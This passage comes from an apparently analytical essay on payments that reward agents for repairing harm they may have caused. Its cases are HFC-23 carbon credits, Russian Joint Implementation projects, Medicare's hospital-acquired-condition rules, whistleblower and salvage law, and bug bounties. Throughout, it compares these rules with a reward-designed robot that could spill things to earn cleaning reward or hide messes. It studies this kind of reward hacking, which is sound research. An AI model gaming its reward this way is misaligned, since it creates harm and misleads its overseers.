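| Intermediate: modest growth until 2008, then none | 5,926 | 5,941 |
| High: steady growth and no burning | 187 | 34,187 |

They favour the middle row, where the two errors almost exactly cancel. That result depends on a growth rate that a single expert suggested. If plant 767 and the Mexican plant would have made no HFC-23 without credits, the middle row becomes a net increase in emissions, equivalent to about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The high projection applies the growth of the whole industry to plants that already existed, although much of that growth would have come from new ones. The low projection assumes that plants would have started burning the gas without being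 paid, though none was known to have done so.

It is unclear whether the CDM's HFC-23 credits raised or lowered total emissions. Even if the errors cancelled out, the incentive to produce the gas remained, because a low limit reduces the total payment but not the payment for each kilogram below the limit.

### When the payer can't refuse

Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for the waste ratio, so that plants would be credited for only part of the gas they burned. Calel (2011) argued in a reply, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, that a more accurate baseline would not be enough, because the CDM's board might pay even if it knew the true baseline.

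His argument uses a game with two moves. Suppose a factory that would not be worth running without credits emits 100 units if it vents its waste gas and 1 unit if it burns it. If the owner invests the money elsewhere, emissions are 0. The owner moves first. The board would prefer that the factory not run, and may announce that it won't issue credits to the factory. But once the factory is running, the board can only choose between 100 units and 1, so it issues the credits. The owner foresees this and starts production.

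In Calel's model, repeating the game doesn't let the board earn a reputation for toughness by refusing a few times. Owners do best by always producing, and the board's best response is always to pay. He concluded that the board needed a way to commit itself to refusing, or else a multilateral fund should pay for the equipment directly. NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* likewise proposed paying plants their extra costs and a reasonable return, instead of the full market value of the credits.

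The path-specific objective also rewards a robot for cleaning up its own spill, but the training keeps that reward from influencing whether the robot spills anything. Nobody can train a factory owner to ignore a foreseeable payment in this way.

Calel was too pessimistic about whether regulators could commit to refusing credits, at least for HFC-23. The rule against crediting new plants was such a commitment, and Munnings and colleagues describe it as effective. As Calel's model predicts, however, plants outside the scheme kept venting the gas. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) reported that total HFC-23 emissions were still rising because of these plants.

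### Russia removes the limits

Events in Russia came close to testing what the limits had been preventing. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, describe three projects at two chemical sites, in Kirovo-Chepetsk and Perm. Each site had one plant making HCFC-22 and another making sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment. Some SF6 escapes as waste during production, and destroying a tonne of it earned 23,900 credits. The three projects received 54 million credits in total, 6% of all those issued under Joint Implementation by April 2014.

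Two of the projects between them covered HFC-23 at both sites and SF6 at Kirovo-Chepetsk. In 2008 and 2009 they followed version 5.2 of the CDM method, including its limits. In June 2011 they changed the calculation and dropped the limits, backdating the change to January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, waste generation at these plants jumped to levels higher than any in their past data or projections, and it stayed high. The third project, for SF6 at Perm, never had limits. It won approval in 2011 or 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008.

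Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of product, and little from higher output. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, waste SF6 at Perm was 16.9% of useful SF6 from 2008 to 2010, up from 2% before the plant could earn credits. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate 28 to 33 million excess credits for the four plants, which is 66% to 79% of the credits issued for periods without limits.

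This evidence is observational, since plants were not randomly assigned to keep or lose their limits and there was no comparable group of uncredited plants. The timing still makes coincidence unlikely. At four plants, and for two gases, waste rose when the plant could first gain from it. Higher demand for refrigerant would have raised output but not the waste ratio. At the plants that dropped their limits, the change was backdated to January 2010, but the jump came in spring 2011. That fits a response by the operators, who could no longer change what they had produced in 2010.

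Kollmuss and colleagues infer that operators made more waste to earn more credits, but the data can't show intent. The companies did not respond to questions from Nature, which first published the Scientific American report. An operator might simply have stopped spending money on keeping waste down. Either way the payment increased the harm, so intent makes little difference to how a payment should be designed.

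How much of the extra gas existed is also unclear. Some monitoring reports recorded plants burning more HFC-23 than they generated, and from 2012 one project no longer reported how much it generated. Russia's national inventory put SF6 emissions at 28 to 53 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2007, yet the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year. The SF6 project at Perm is especially hard to interpret because its owners drew up the plan years after some of the waste it covered was generated. Operators may have made some of the excess waste on purpose, and some may have existed only on paper. Hanoi's rat bounty had both problems too, since people farmed rats and turned in tails from rats that were still alive.

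Outside checks failed. One auditing firm confirmed the original plans, which stated that the sites had already been burning some of their HFC-23 before the projects began. A second firm then confirmed revised documents stating that they had burned none. Only 3% of Joint Implementation credits went through international oversight, and host countries approved the rest themselves. A host country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued, which should have made it careful not to issue too many. But Russia had far more allowances than it needed, because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet collapse, so it lost little by issuing too many credits.

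### A 1% benchmark and a ban

The CDM's version 6 limited credits to a waste ratio of 1%. Even DuPont's efficient plant made more waste than that, so a plant gains nothing under this rule by wasting more. The next table uses Wara's prices to show the credit revenue per kilogram of HCFC-22 under three rules. It assumes that the plant's past ratio was at least 3% and that its output is still below any limit that applies.

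| Plant's actual waste ratio | No limit on the ratio, as in Russia after 2011 | 3% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | €1.58 | €1.58 | €1.05 |
| 3% | €3.16 | €3.16 | €1.05 |
| 4% | €4.21 | €3.16 | €1.05 |

Under the 1% limit, a plant still earns €1.05 in credits for each extra kilogram of refrigerant it makes, up to its highest past output. That is less than the refrigerant's price, so making it only to throw it away would probably lose money, but the credits could still lead a plant to make more. The benchmark removed one of the two ways to inflate credits and made the other less profitable.

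Crediting plants for only part of the waste they burned also made the scheme vulnerable to low credit prices. A plant with 3% waste has to burn three tonnes to be credited for one. By Wara's cost figures, including the cost of the incinerator, the plant loses money on burning the waste when credits sell for less than about €0.77. Credits like those from the Russian plants had sold for more than €20 in 2008 and were worth less than €1 by 2015.

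The new benchmark was little tested, because plants kept their old limits until their first crediting periods ended, and by then the largest market had closed. For the 12 plants that Munnings and colleagues studied, those periods ended between June 2013 and April 2016. The European Union barred companies in its emissions trading system from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had done the same from December 2012. A ban by buyers avoids Calel's problem, because it doesn't depend on the CDM's board refusing a plant that is already running. But it also ends payment for genuine burning. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM plants would release the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme and went back to venting.

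### What an outside benchmark costs

The robot that worked two shifts illustrates the advantages and drawbacks of a benchmark. With a new baseline for each shift, it scored 19 if it spilled just before the reset and 11 if it did not. Suppose the designer instead uses a fixed baseline of one mess, taken from similar rooms elsewhere. At each step, the robot then earns 1 minus the number of messes in the room.

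| Robot | First shift | Second shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans both messes, then waits | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Cleans both, waits twice, spills twice, then cleans both again | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The honest robot now scores 4 points more than the dishonest one, and would at any fixed baseline, because the robot's own behaviour no longer affects the baseline. But the honest robot earns 6 points in the second shift for standing in a clean room. If the designer sets the baseline at zero instead, the honest robot's total is −1, although it has cleaned up everything there was to clean.

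The level of the baseline matters for factories because, unlike the robot, they can choose whether to join. Suppose the benchmark is 100 units for every factory. A factory that would have emitted 60 joins and collects 40 credits for doing nothing. One that would have emitted 150 has to cut 50 units before it earns its first credit, so it may stay out even though it has more to clean up. Economists call this adverse selection. Raising the benchmark attracts more of the dirty factories but also pays the clean ones more for nothing, and lowering it does the reverse.

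Burning HFC-23 was unusually cheap, so a plant could be paid for only a third of its reductions and still profit at 2006 prices. Munnings and colleagues warn that projects with higher costs might not join on those terms.

### Baselines under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, the successor to the CDM, lets methods use either kind of baseline. Its rules are in UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a standard from the UN climate body that took effect on 16 May 2025. A method for a given type of project has to start from one of three things:

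- the emissions of the best available technology that is economically feasible and environmentally sound
- the average emissions of the best-performing comparable plants, drawn from at most the top 20%
- the project's actual or historical emissions.

Under the third option, the baseline must fall in the first year by at least 10% of the expected cut in emissions, or by more if the data are very uncertain. If a plant used to emit 100 units and expects to emit 20, its baseline must fall by at least 8, to 92 or lower. *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, an announcement carried by Scoop, gives the example of a baseline 10% below business as usual, which matches this rule only if the project is expected to eliminate its emissions entirely. All baselines must also fall in later years, normally by at least 1% of the starting baseline a year, though an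 exemption can be requested for methods that use the first two options.

Carbon Market Watch's *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025), commenting on the draft, called the proposed reduction too low to meet its stated climate aims. A larger reduction would mean fewer credits, but it would not stop plants from inflating their baselines. If a plant with a history of 100 units burns all its waste, it gets 90 credits in the first year. If it first raises its history to 150, it gets 135. Each extra unit of past pollution earns 0.9 of a credit. With a 50% reduction, each would earn 0.5, which could still be profitable because HFC-23 is cheap to make and burn.

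The standard has two other defences. First, projects must compare their baseline each year with a cautious estimate of business as usual and use whichever is lower. This helps if the estimate comes from outside data, such as the emissions of recently built plants. But the standard also allows an estimate based on the plant's own past emissions, and inflating those would raise both figures. Second, anyone proposing a method must identify perverse incentives to inflate reductions, including cases where credits could lead to higher output, and ensure that the method avoids them. The standard gives no formula for this, so whoever writes and reviews each method must work out how to do it.

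Version 2.0, a later draft of UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, extends the rules to programmes that group many projects and keeps the same three options.

The standard allows historical baselines where little is known about the emissions of similar plants. This is practical, because a benchmark requires data from comparable plants. But it also means that a plant may supply its own baseline when outsiders are least able to tell whether that baseline is inflated.

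## Rules that refuse payment for self-caused harm in hospitals, whistleblowing and salvage

Some institutions that pay for repair ask whether the claimant caused the harm, and pay less or nothing if it did, instead of estimating a baseline. This works only if someone can establish the cause well enough to decide the payment. Researchers have studied the question most closely in American hospitals, where much of the evidence comes from the party seeking payment, as it does in the carbon markets.

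### How a complication can raise a hospital's income

Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, pays most hospitals a fixed sum per case that depends on the patient's diagnosis group. A second diagnosis, such as a serious infection, can move the case into a group with a higher payment. Until 2008, the hospital received the higher payment even if the patient had caught the infection there.

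In *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances*, Eappen and colleagues (2013) examined the accounts of a nonprofit chain of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. Of 34,256 surgical patients discharged in 2010, 1,820 had at least one major complication. The main measure was revenue minus variable costs, such as supplies, which rise with each patient's treatment. Buildings and other fixed costs are included only in the last row.

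| Average margin per patient | No complication | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance, before fixed costs | $16,936 | $55,953 |
| Medicare, before fixed costs | $1,880 | $3,629 |
| All patients, before fixed costs | $7,642 | $15,726 |
| All patients, after all costs | $1,013 | −$6,422 |

The relevant row depends on the decision. A hospital with empty beds pays for its buildings anyway, so in the short run it gains from a complication. A full hospital may have to turn away another paying patient, and over many years every hospital must cover its fixed costs. Complications also lowered the margin for patients who paid their own bills or had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

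A smaller study also found that a complication brings in money in the short run but loses it once all costs count. *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances* reviewed 276 bowel operations at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and calculated what Medicare would have paid for each. With complications, the average payment rose from $23,231 to $35,651, but total costs rose from $23,101 to $48,180, so the hospital lost over $12,000 per patient with complications. Variable costs rose only from $8,535 to $17,848, so before fixed costs the hospital was left with $17,803 from a patient with complications and $14,696 from a patient without them.

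A hospital that spends money on preventing infections may lose income if it succeeds. Eappen told the Harvard Gazette (2013) that "reducing harm and improving quality is perversely penalized" in American health care. Neither study suggests that surgeons harm patients for money.

### A billing code in place of a finding of cause

In the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, Congress told the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, to choose conditions that are expensive or common, raise the payment when they appear as a second diagnosis, and could reasonably have been prevented. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions* now lists 14 categories, including surgical instruments left inside patients, severe pressure ulcers, falls, and infections from catheters. Since 1 October 2008, Medicare has paid as though the condition were absent when a patient develops one of these in hospital.

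The hospital attaches a code to each diagnosis on the bill, and no investigator looks into how each infection began. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions and Present on Admission Indicator Reporting Provision* (2014) explains how each code affects the payment.

| Code | Meaning | Does Medicare pay extra for a listed condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Present on admission | Yes |
| N | Not present on admission | No |
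| U | The records are too poor to tell | No |
| W | The clinicians cannot tell | Yes |

The last two rows show how the rule divides the burden of proof. A hospital loses the extra payment if its records are inadequate, so it can't profit from keeping poor records. If the records are good but clinicians can't determine whether the patient had the condition on admission, Medicare pays the extra amount.

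The code records when a condition appeared, and Medicare uses that timing as a proxy for cause. In effect, Medicare compares the patient with a starting-state baseline and holds the hospital responsible for any listed condition that appears later. This can miss harm the hospital caused, because admission begins when a doctor orders it, and anything that develops earlier, in the emergency department or during outpatient surgery, counts as present on admission. An infection from a catheter that the hospital's own emergency staff inserted can therefore earn the higher payment. Conversely, CMS's *Publicly Reported DRA HAC Measures Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) notes that a rib broken during necessary resuscitation counts against the hospital in the public figures on falls and trauma, though those figures don't affect payment.

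Limiting the list to preventable conditions makes timing a better guide to cause. Timing works well for a fall on the ward, which has an obvious date, but less well for infections, because a patient may arrive with one that nobody has yet detected. Hospitals typically treat an infection as present on admission if they find it within about 48 hours, according to Bastani, Goh and Bayati in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*. The hospital can therefore be blamed for an infection caught elsewhere if the test is slow, and an infection caught in the hospital on the first day can be recorded as present on admission if the test is early.

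### Whether care changed or only the records

The best-known evaluation, *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012), found no effect on infections. It followed 398 hospitals or health systems from January 2006 to March 2011 and compared two infections on Medicare's list with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which was not on the list. If the rule worked, the listed infections should have fallen faster after October 2008 than their earlier trend predicted, while the pneumonia should not have.

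| Infection | On Medicare's list? | Rate after the rule relative to before, adjusted for trend |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream infection from a central catheter | Yes | 1.00 |
| Urinary infection from a catheter | Yes | 1.03 |
| Pneumonia on a ventilator | No | 0.99 |

None of these ratios differed significantly from 1. All three infections had been declining since well before Medicare's rule, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the existing decline look like an effect of the rule. Results were similar in hospitals with many Medicare patients and those with few. The data came from a national infection surveillance network, not bills, so hospitals couldn't have produced or hidden an effect by changing their billing codes.

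One explanation is that the rule rarely cost hospitals money. *Centers for medicare and medicaid services hospital-acquired conditions policy* (Calderwood, Kawai and colleagues, 2018) examined the rule's effect on payment for the same two catheter infections. According to the trade journal OR Manager, the data covered more than 65 million Medicare patients from 2007 to 2011, with codes for the bloodstream infection in 0.23% of hospital stays and for the urinary infection in 0.06%. After the rule took effect, hospitals marked about 82% of the bloodstream infections and 91% of the urinary ones as present on admission. Infection Control Today's *CMS Policy to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Conditions Had Minimal Impact* (2018) adds that the codes appeared far less often than national estimates of infections would predict. Even when a hospital reported that the infection began there, the payment changed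 for only 0.4% of the bloodstream infections and 5.7% of the urinary ones.

Those last figures are so low because Medicare does not reduce the payment if the patient has any other diagnosis that justifies the higher-paying group. Patients who catch infections from catheters are often very ill already, so they tend to have such a diagnosis.

The bowel operations give a rough idea of how often Medicare would have to refuse. A complication there added $12,420 to the payment and $9,313 to variable costs. If Medicare withheld the extra payment in a share q of cases, the hospital's average short-run gain would be

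12,420 × (1 − q) − 9,313,

which is negative when q is above 25%. Most of those complications are probably not on Medicare's list, so the threshold for catheter infections may be quite different. But the rule changed the payment for fewer than one in a hundred of the catheter infections that hospitals coded, which is nowhere near it. The calculation also shows why refusing payment could work in a hospital without any fine. A robot that spills and mops up for free breaks even when the designer withholds its reward, whereas a hospital still has to pay for the treatment.

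Some evidence does suggest that the 2008 rule helped. *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes Following Implementation of a Medicare Pay-for-Performance* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2021) compared operations covered by the rule with gallbladder and appendix operations that were not, using about 1.3 million Medicare stays between 2004 and 2017. Relative to the comparison group, surgical infections fell by 0.3 percentage points, stays became half a day shorter, and costs fell by 8.1%. Deaths did not fall, nor did blood clots, which the rule also covered.

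This study supports the rule less strongly than it first appears to. Infections fell by 0.15 points in the covered operations and rose by 0.14 points in the others, so about half of the estimated benefit comes from the comparison group getting worse. The infection counts also come from billing data, which can't distinguish a hospital that prevents an infection from one that stops recording it. The study covers different infections from the ones Lee and colleagues followed, so both results could be right.

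### How far hospitals misreport

A bill doesn't show whether a patient caught an infection outside the hospital. To get around this, Bastani and colleagues compared states that already required hospitals to report infections, and had measures to ensure accurate reports, with more loosely regulated states. Hospitals in the strictly regulated states should give better care, and so cause fewer infections, and should be better at detecting infections that patients bring with them. If all hospitals report honestly, those in the loosely regulated states should therefore report more infections acquired in the hospital and fewer from outside.

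The claims data contradicted that prediction, which suggests that hospitals in loosely regulated states were hiding some of their own infections or reporting them as present on admission. Bastani and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 of nearly 60,000 claims a year for infections present on admission, or 18.5%, were for infections acquired in the hospital, and that these cost Medicare about $200 million. The estimate depends on the assumption that patients in the two groups of states didn't differ in ways the data failed to capture. It also doesn't separate deliberate miscoding from error, since a manager who wants the money and a nurse who fails to record the date of an infection can produce the same false code.

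An audit by the US health department's inspector general was more reassuring. Coders checked 5,491 present-on-admission codes on 698 Medicare claims from October 2008, the first month of the rule, and HHS OIG's *Assessment of Hospital Reporting of Present on Admission Indicators on Medicare Claims* (2012) found that 3% were wrong. Of the 180 errors, 32 involved conditions still developing when the patient arrived, such as pneumonia or pressure ulcers, and for 50 others the records clearly contradicted the code.

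The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The auditors checked codes for every kind of diagnosis, and most of those codes had no effect on payment under the rule. At the rates OR Manager reports, only about two of the 698 claims would include either catheter infection. An audit of that size can show that hospitals code accurately in general, but not that they do so when the code determines whether they get paid. To test that, auditors would have to select bills that report a listed infection as present on admission.

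Bastani and colleagues also warn that larger penalties could make matters worse, because a hospital can avoid a penalty by misreporting infections instead of preventing them, and misreporting may be cheaper. They recommend targeting audits at suspicious hospitals and creating a national version of the stricter states' reporting rules.

### Fining the worst quarter

Medicare added a larger penalty in October 2014. Each year it ranks hospitals on six measures of harm and cuts all its inpatient payments to the worst quarter by 1%. A hospital that receives $100 million a year in these payments would lose $1 million, whatever it earned from treating the complications. Nobody has to decide who caused any single infection. Five of the six measures come from medical charts or laboratory results that hospitals send to the national surveillance network, so a hospital can't improve its scores on those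 five by changing billing codes.

Ranking judges each hospital against other hospitals, so a hospital also can't inflate its own baseline, as some factories could under the carbon rules. But a quarter of hospitals will always lose money, even if all of them improve, and a hospital safely in the middle of the ranking gains nothing from preventing one more infection.

The latest evaluation, *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025), looked at infections after colon operations and abdominal hysterectomies, both of which count towards the ranking. It compared each with four groups of other operations, before and after the penalties began, and found no significant change in any of the eight comparisons. The main analysis ends in September 2015, only a year after the first penalties, but adding data from 2016 and 2017 gave similar results.

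These estimates can't rule out a modest effect. For colon operations, their margins of error run from about 8 fewer infections per 1,000 patients to about 10 more. Estimates using one alternative definition of infection showed a drop of 5 to 8 per 1,000, but Gai distrusts that definition because it misses many infections that others include. Billing codes are also a poor record of infections.

Earlier studies of the programme disagree. Gai cites a 2019 study of Michigan hospitals that found no improvement linked to the penalties, and a 2024 study of 2,896 hospitals that found significant reductions. Other research Gai reviews found that the penalties fell more often on large teaching hospitals with many poor patients, and that they didn't reliably reflect the quality of care. So the larger penalty avoids the argument over who caused each infection, but only by loosening the connection between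 what a hospital does and what it pays.

### Whistleblowers who took part

A hospital that knowingly marks infections that patients caught there as present on admission makes a false claim on the government. A staff member who knows this can sue under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private people bring fraud cases on the government's behalf. The person who sues normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

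Without an exception, this reward would encourage employees to create fraud. A company found liable can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who arranged a fraud costing the government $1 million and then reported it could therefore collect up to $900,000 of the money the employer paid.

Under the act, a court may reduce the share of a person who sued if it finds that they "planned and initiated" the fraud. It may cut the share as far as it thinks appropriate, taking into account how much the person did to advance the case. This rule does not cover a clerk who merely carried out orders, because the clerk neither planned nor initiated the fraud. If a criminal court convicts the person who sued for a role in the fraud, they must leave the case and receive nothing, though the government can continue without them.

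The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Rule 21F-16 excludes from that calculation any penalty the whistleblower has to pay, and any penalty on a firm whose liability rests substantially on conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. If a case brings in $10 million, of which $4 million comes from a firm that broke the law because of the whistleblower's scheme, the award is 10% to 30% of the remaining $6 million. The SEC can also reduce an award for other culpable conduct, and a whistleblower convicted of a related crime gets nothing.

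The SEC's rule comes close to paying whistleblowers only for harm they didn't cause, because it excludes the self-caused part before the award is calculated. The False Claims Act instead lets a judge decide how much to reduce the award.

### Salvors and programmers

Marine salvage has had the same problem for longer. A salvor who rescues a ship earns a reward that depends partly on the value saved and the degree of danger, so a careless or dishonest tug captain could profit from danger they helped cause. Article 18 of the 1989 International Convention on Salvage allows a court or arbitrator to withhold all or part of the payment to the extent that the salvor's fault or neglect made the rescue necessary or more difficult. The court or arbitrator can also withhold payment for fraud or other dishonest conduct.

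Fault is much easier to prove than a plan to cause harm. If a tug carelessly pushes a ship onto a sandbank and then pulls it off, the ship's owner doesn't have to show that the crew grounded it to get the salvage work. The words "to the extent" also let a court withhold only part of the reward. For example, it could halve a $1 million reward if a storm and the tug's carelessness contributed equally to the danger.

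Article 18 can reduce the reward to zero but no further. Ordinary liability for negligence can leave salvors owing money, as it did in the *Tojo Maru* case, which Britain's House of Lords decided in 1971. A salvor's diver had caused an explosion by firing a bolt into the side of a tanker that still contained explosive gas. The salvors eventually saved the ship, but they were liable for the explosion damage, which exceeded their reward.

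Software companies face a newer version of the problem when they offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders for reporting security flaws. A programmer could plant a flaw and then report it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long refused to pay anyone who wrote the flawed code or helped bring it into the project. It can apply this rule without proving that the flaw was deliberate or careless, because software projects normally record who wrote and approved each change. Honest programmers who find their own mistakes also lose the bounty, but Mozilla already pays its employees to fix theirs.

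### What each rule requires

The rules differ mainly in how much somebody has to prove before the payment changes.

| Rule | What somebody has to establish | Who establishes it | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's 2008 rule | Timing: the condition arose after admission | The hospital, which loses if its records are poor | Denies the extra payment |
| Medicare's 2014 penalty | A place in the worst quarter | CMS, from data that hospitals report | Takes 1% of all inpatient payments |
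| False Claims Act | Planning and initiating the fraud, or a conviction | In practice, whoever wants the share cut; prosecutors for a conviction | Reduces it, or denies it after a conviction |
| SEC rule | Directing, planning or initiating the conduct, or a conviction | The SEC; prosecutors for a conviction | Leaves out the self-caused part, or denies it all after a conviction |
| Salvage Convention | Fault, neglect or dishonesty | Usually the shipowner | Reduces or denies it |
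| Mozilla's bounty | Having written or helped to contribute the code | Mozilla, from its own records | Denies it |

Timing and authorship are easy to check, so Medicare and Mozilla can apply their rules without a trial. Medicare's records are easier to manipulate because hospitals write their own admission codes, whereas a programmer can't easily rewrite a project's history after reporting a flaw. Proving intent or fault usually requires witnesses and a hearing, which is affordable when a ship or a large fraud is at stake but would cost more than the payment for most urinary infections.

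A higher standard of proof also lets more guilty claimants keep their money. A tug captain who deliberately endangers a ship can lose the reward even if only carelessness is proved, while someone who planned a fraud and then reported it keeps a full share unless a court finds that they planned it. In terms of the earlier calculation about fines, requiring proof of planning lowers both the chance of catching a guilty agent and the chance of penalizing an innocent one.

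### Why the law still pays some accomplices

Since 1863, American whistleblower law has deliberately allowed some people who took part in a fraud to collect rewards for reporting it. Senator Jacob Howard defended the original False Claims Act that year as "setting a rogue to catch a rogue". The people who know which invoices are false often helped to prepare them. Salvage differs because a tug's crew seldom has knowledge that other rescuers need, so little is lost by refusing to pay a salvor who was at fault.

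An accomplice's information can be worth a lot of money. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, had helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities, and in 2007 he began telling the US government how the bank did it. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to 40 months in prison. In 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million, and in 2012 the Internal Revenue Service awarded Birkenfeld $104 million. The tax whistleblower law denies an award after a conviction only if the person planned and initiated the scheme. Under the False Claims Act, a conviction for any role in the fraud would have disqualified him from an award.

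Paying accomplices also makes fraud riskier to organize, since everyone whose help the organizer needs has a reason to report it. But an employee can join someone else's scheme intending to report it later. The award is a share of the money recovered, so such an employee may also gain by waiting while the fraud grows, though the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

These payments are still much less dangerous than paying the planner. If a fraud would have gone ahead with another clerk, paying this one doesn't create the harm that the report uncovers. That reasoning fails when the fraud would not have happened without the clerk's help, even though the clerk planned nothing.

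## Accidents, prevention, concealment and harm done through others

All five proposals can stop a robot from spilling things on purpose in order to mop them up. They differ in how they treat accidental spills, spills the robot foresees and could prevent, messes it makes that nobody notices, and messes it shares the blame for. A clerk who helps with somebody else's fraud is a hard case of this last kind, because two people caused the same harm.

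The table compares the rules in an otherwise clean room over a six-step shift, with no discount and no effort penalty. Each number is how much more the robot earns for the behaviour in the column heading than for the alternative, so a negative number means the rule rewards the wrong behaviour more. Where a cell has two numbers, the result depends on a design choice. The top row shows the original faulty rule for comparison.

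| Rule | Mop up its own accident | Avoid the accident | Prevent a spill | Mop up instead of hiding | Not prompt another's spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain payment: +1 per cleaning | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| State score: −1 per mess per step | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Inaction baseline: messes without the robot, minus actual messes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 or −4 |
| Stake removed: +1 per cleaning, scored as if actions could not change how many messes arrive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
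| Charge: +1 per cleaning, −2 per mess traced to the robot | 1 | 1 | −1 or 1 | −0.6 | 1 or −1 |
| Separate credit: +1 per cleaning, credited only to the choice made at that step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Accidents

Suppose the robot knocks over a cup at step 3. It can mop up at step 4 or leave the puddle for the rest of the shift. Under the state score, it gets −1 if it mops up and −4 if it doesn't, a difference of 3. The inaction baseline gives the same difference, because the floor would have stayed clean without the robot. The other rules give a reward of 1 for the cleaning. The charge of 2 applies whether or not the robot mops up, so it doesn't affect that choice.

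Refusing credit for repairing self-caused harm, as many institutions do, fails here. If mopping costs 0.1 in effort, the robot leaves the puddle.

Suppose the designer instead deducts 1 when the spill happens and adds 1 when the robot cleans it up. Leaving the puddle now scores −1 and mopping it up scores −0.1. Under either rule, the robot gains nothing by spilling deliberately and then cleaning up, but only the second rule gives it a reason to clean up after an accident. However, the second rule requires somebody to notice every spill, whereas a designer who refuses credit only has to investigate the messes for which the robot claims a reward.

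Equal charges and credits also give the robot no reason to be careful. If it hurries with a full bucket and spills on one trip in ten, it loses nothing as long as it mops up each time. With a charge of 2, it loses 1 per accident after the cleaning reward, so hurrying loses it an average of 0.1 per trip. The state score has the same effect here, because the puddle is on the floor for one step. Removing the stake or separating the credit gives the robot no reason to be careful.

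An agent that has just caused damage is often best placed to repair it. Li and colleagues argue that relying on human operators to correct every failure won't scale as agents gain autonomy. In their example of the malicious software update, every step looked safe to the agent, so a penalty could hardly have taught it to avoid that mistake. But they assume a classifier that correctly labels each state as harmful or safe, which excludes the possibility that the agent hides what it has done.

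The ice-cream task gives another reason to let agents respond to their own accidents. If an agent accidentally pushes the person out of the way, refusing to use the short path afterwards would not undo the push. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent that refused would do worse even on the score that penalizes pushing. Their figures imply about 0.5 for that agent, compared with 0.9 for the one that adapts.

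### Prevention

Suppose somebody has left a bucket on the edge of a shelf. It will fall at step 3 unless the robot moves it at step 2. If it falls, the robot can mop up at step 4.

Under plain payment, the robot earns 0 for moving the bucket and 1 for letting it fall and then mopping up, so it prefers a spill to preventing one. Under the state score, those actions score 0 and −1. Under the inaction baseline, doing nothing would leave a mess after each of the last four steps, so the robot earns 4 for moving the bucket and 3 for letting it fall and then mopping up. The state score and the inaction baseline therefore both favour prevention by one point. A stepwise baseline favours prevention only if it takes future steps into account.

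These two rules also determine whether the robot prevents a mess or does other work. In a room with more messes than the robot can clean, moving the bucket at step 2 saves 4 points, while cleaning an existing mess at that step saves 5. The robot therefore lets the bucket fall unless the fall would make at least two messes.

If the designer has removed the robot's stake in the number of messes, the robot gains nothing by moving the bucket. The designer calculates future messes as if the robot had waited, so the spill is counted either way, and moving the bucket and waiting both score 1. Separate credit has the same result, because moving the bucket earns nothing at that step and training doesn't credit the later cleaning to the decision to wait.

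Indifference is still better than the incentive plain payment creates. If a colleague has already put the bucket safely on the floor, a robot on plain payment gains 1 by putting it back on the edge, while a robot under either of these rules gains nothing. But a designer who wants prevention has to reward it separately, for instance through an overseer's approval.

If the default action is to wait, the robot is not charged when somebody else's bucket falls, and it earns 1 for mopping up. Preventing the fall scores 0, which is one point worse. If the default is to make the bucket safe, the fall counts as harm by the robot. Letting the bucket fall and then mopping up scores 1 − 2 = −1, so prevention is better by one point.

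Paying for prevention can also lead an agent to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues define interference as departing from the default course of action for a purpose other than the task. They want an agent to leave a visitor alone even when the visitor is about to knock over a vase, since the agent would not have caused the damage. Someone paying for an undamaged room would want the agent to stop the visitor.

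They show that the incentive to interfere arises easily. In their smallest example, the world changes irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent prevents it, and the agent earns reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has a reason to prevent the change unless tasks that need the new state are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need the old one. A reward for preserving options therefore gives a robot much the same reason to stop a diner from eating as to stop a bucket from falling. Scoring messes avoids this problem but still rewards the robot for locking people out.

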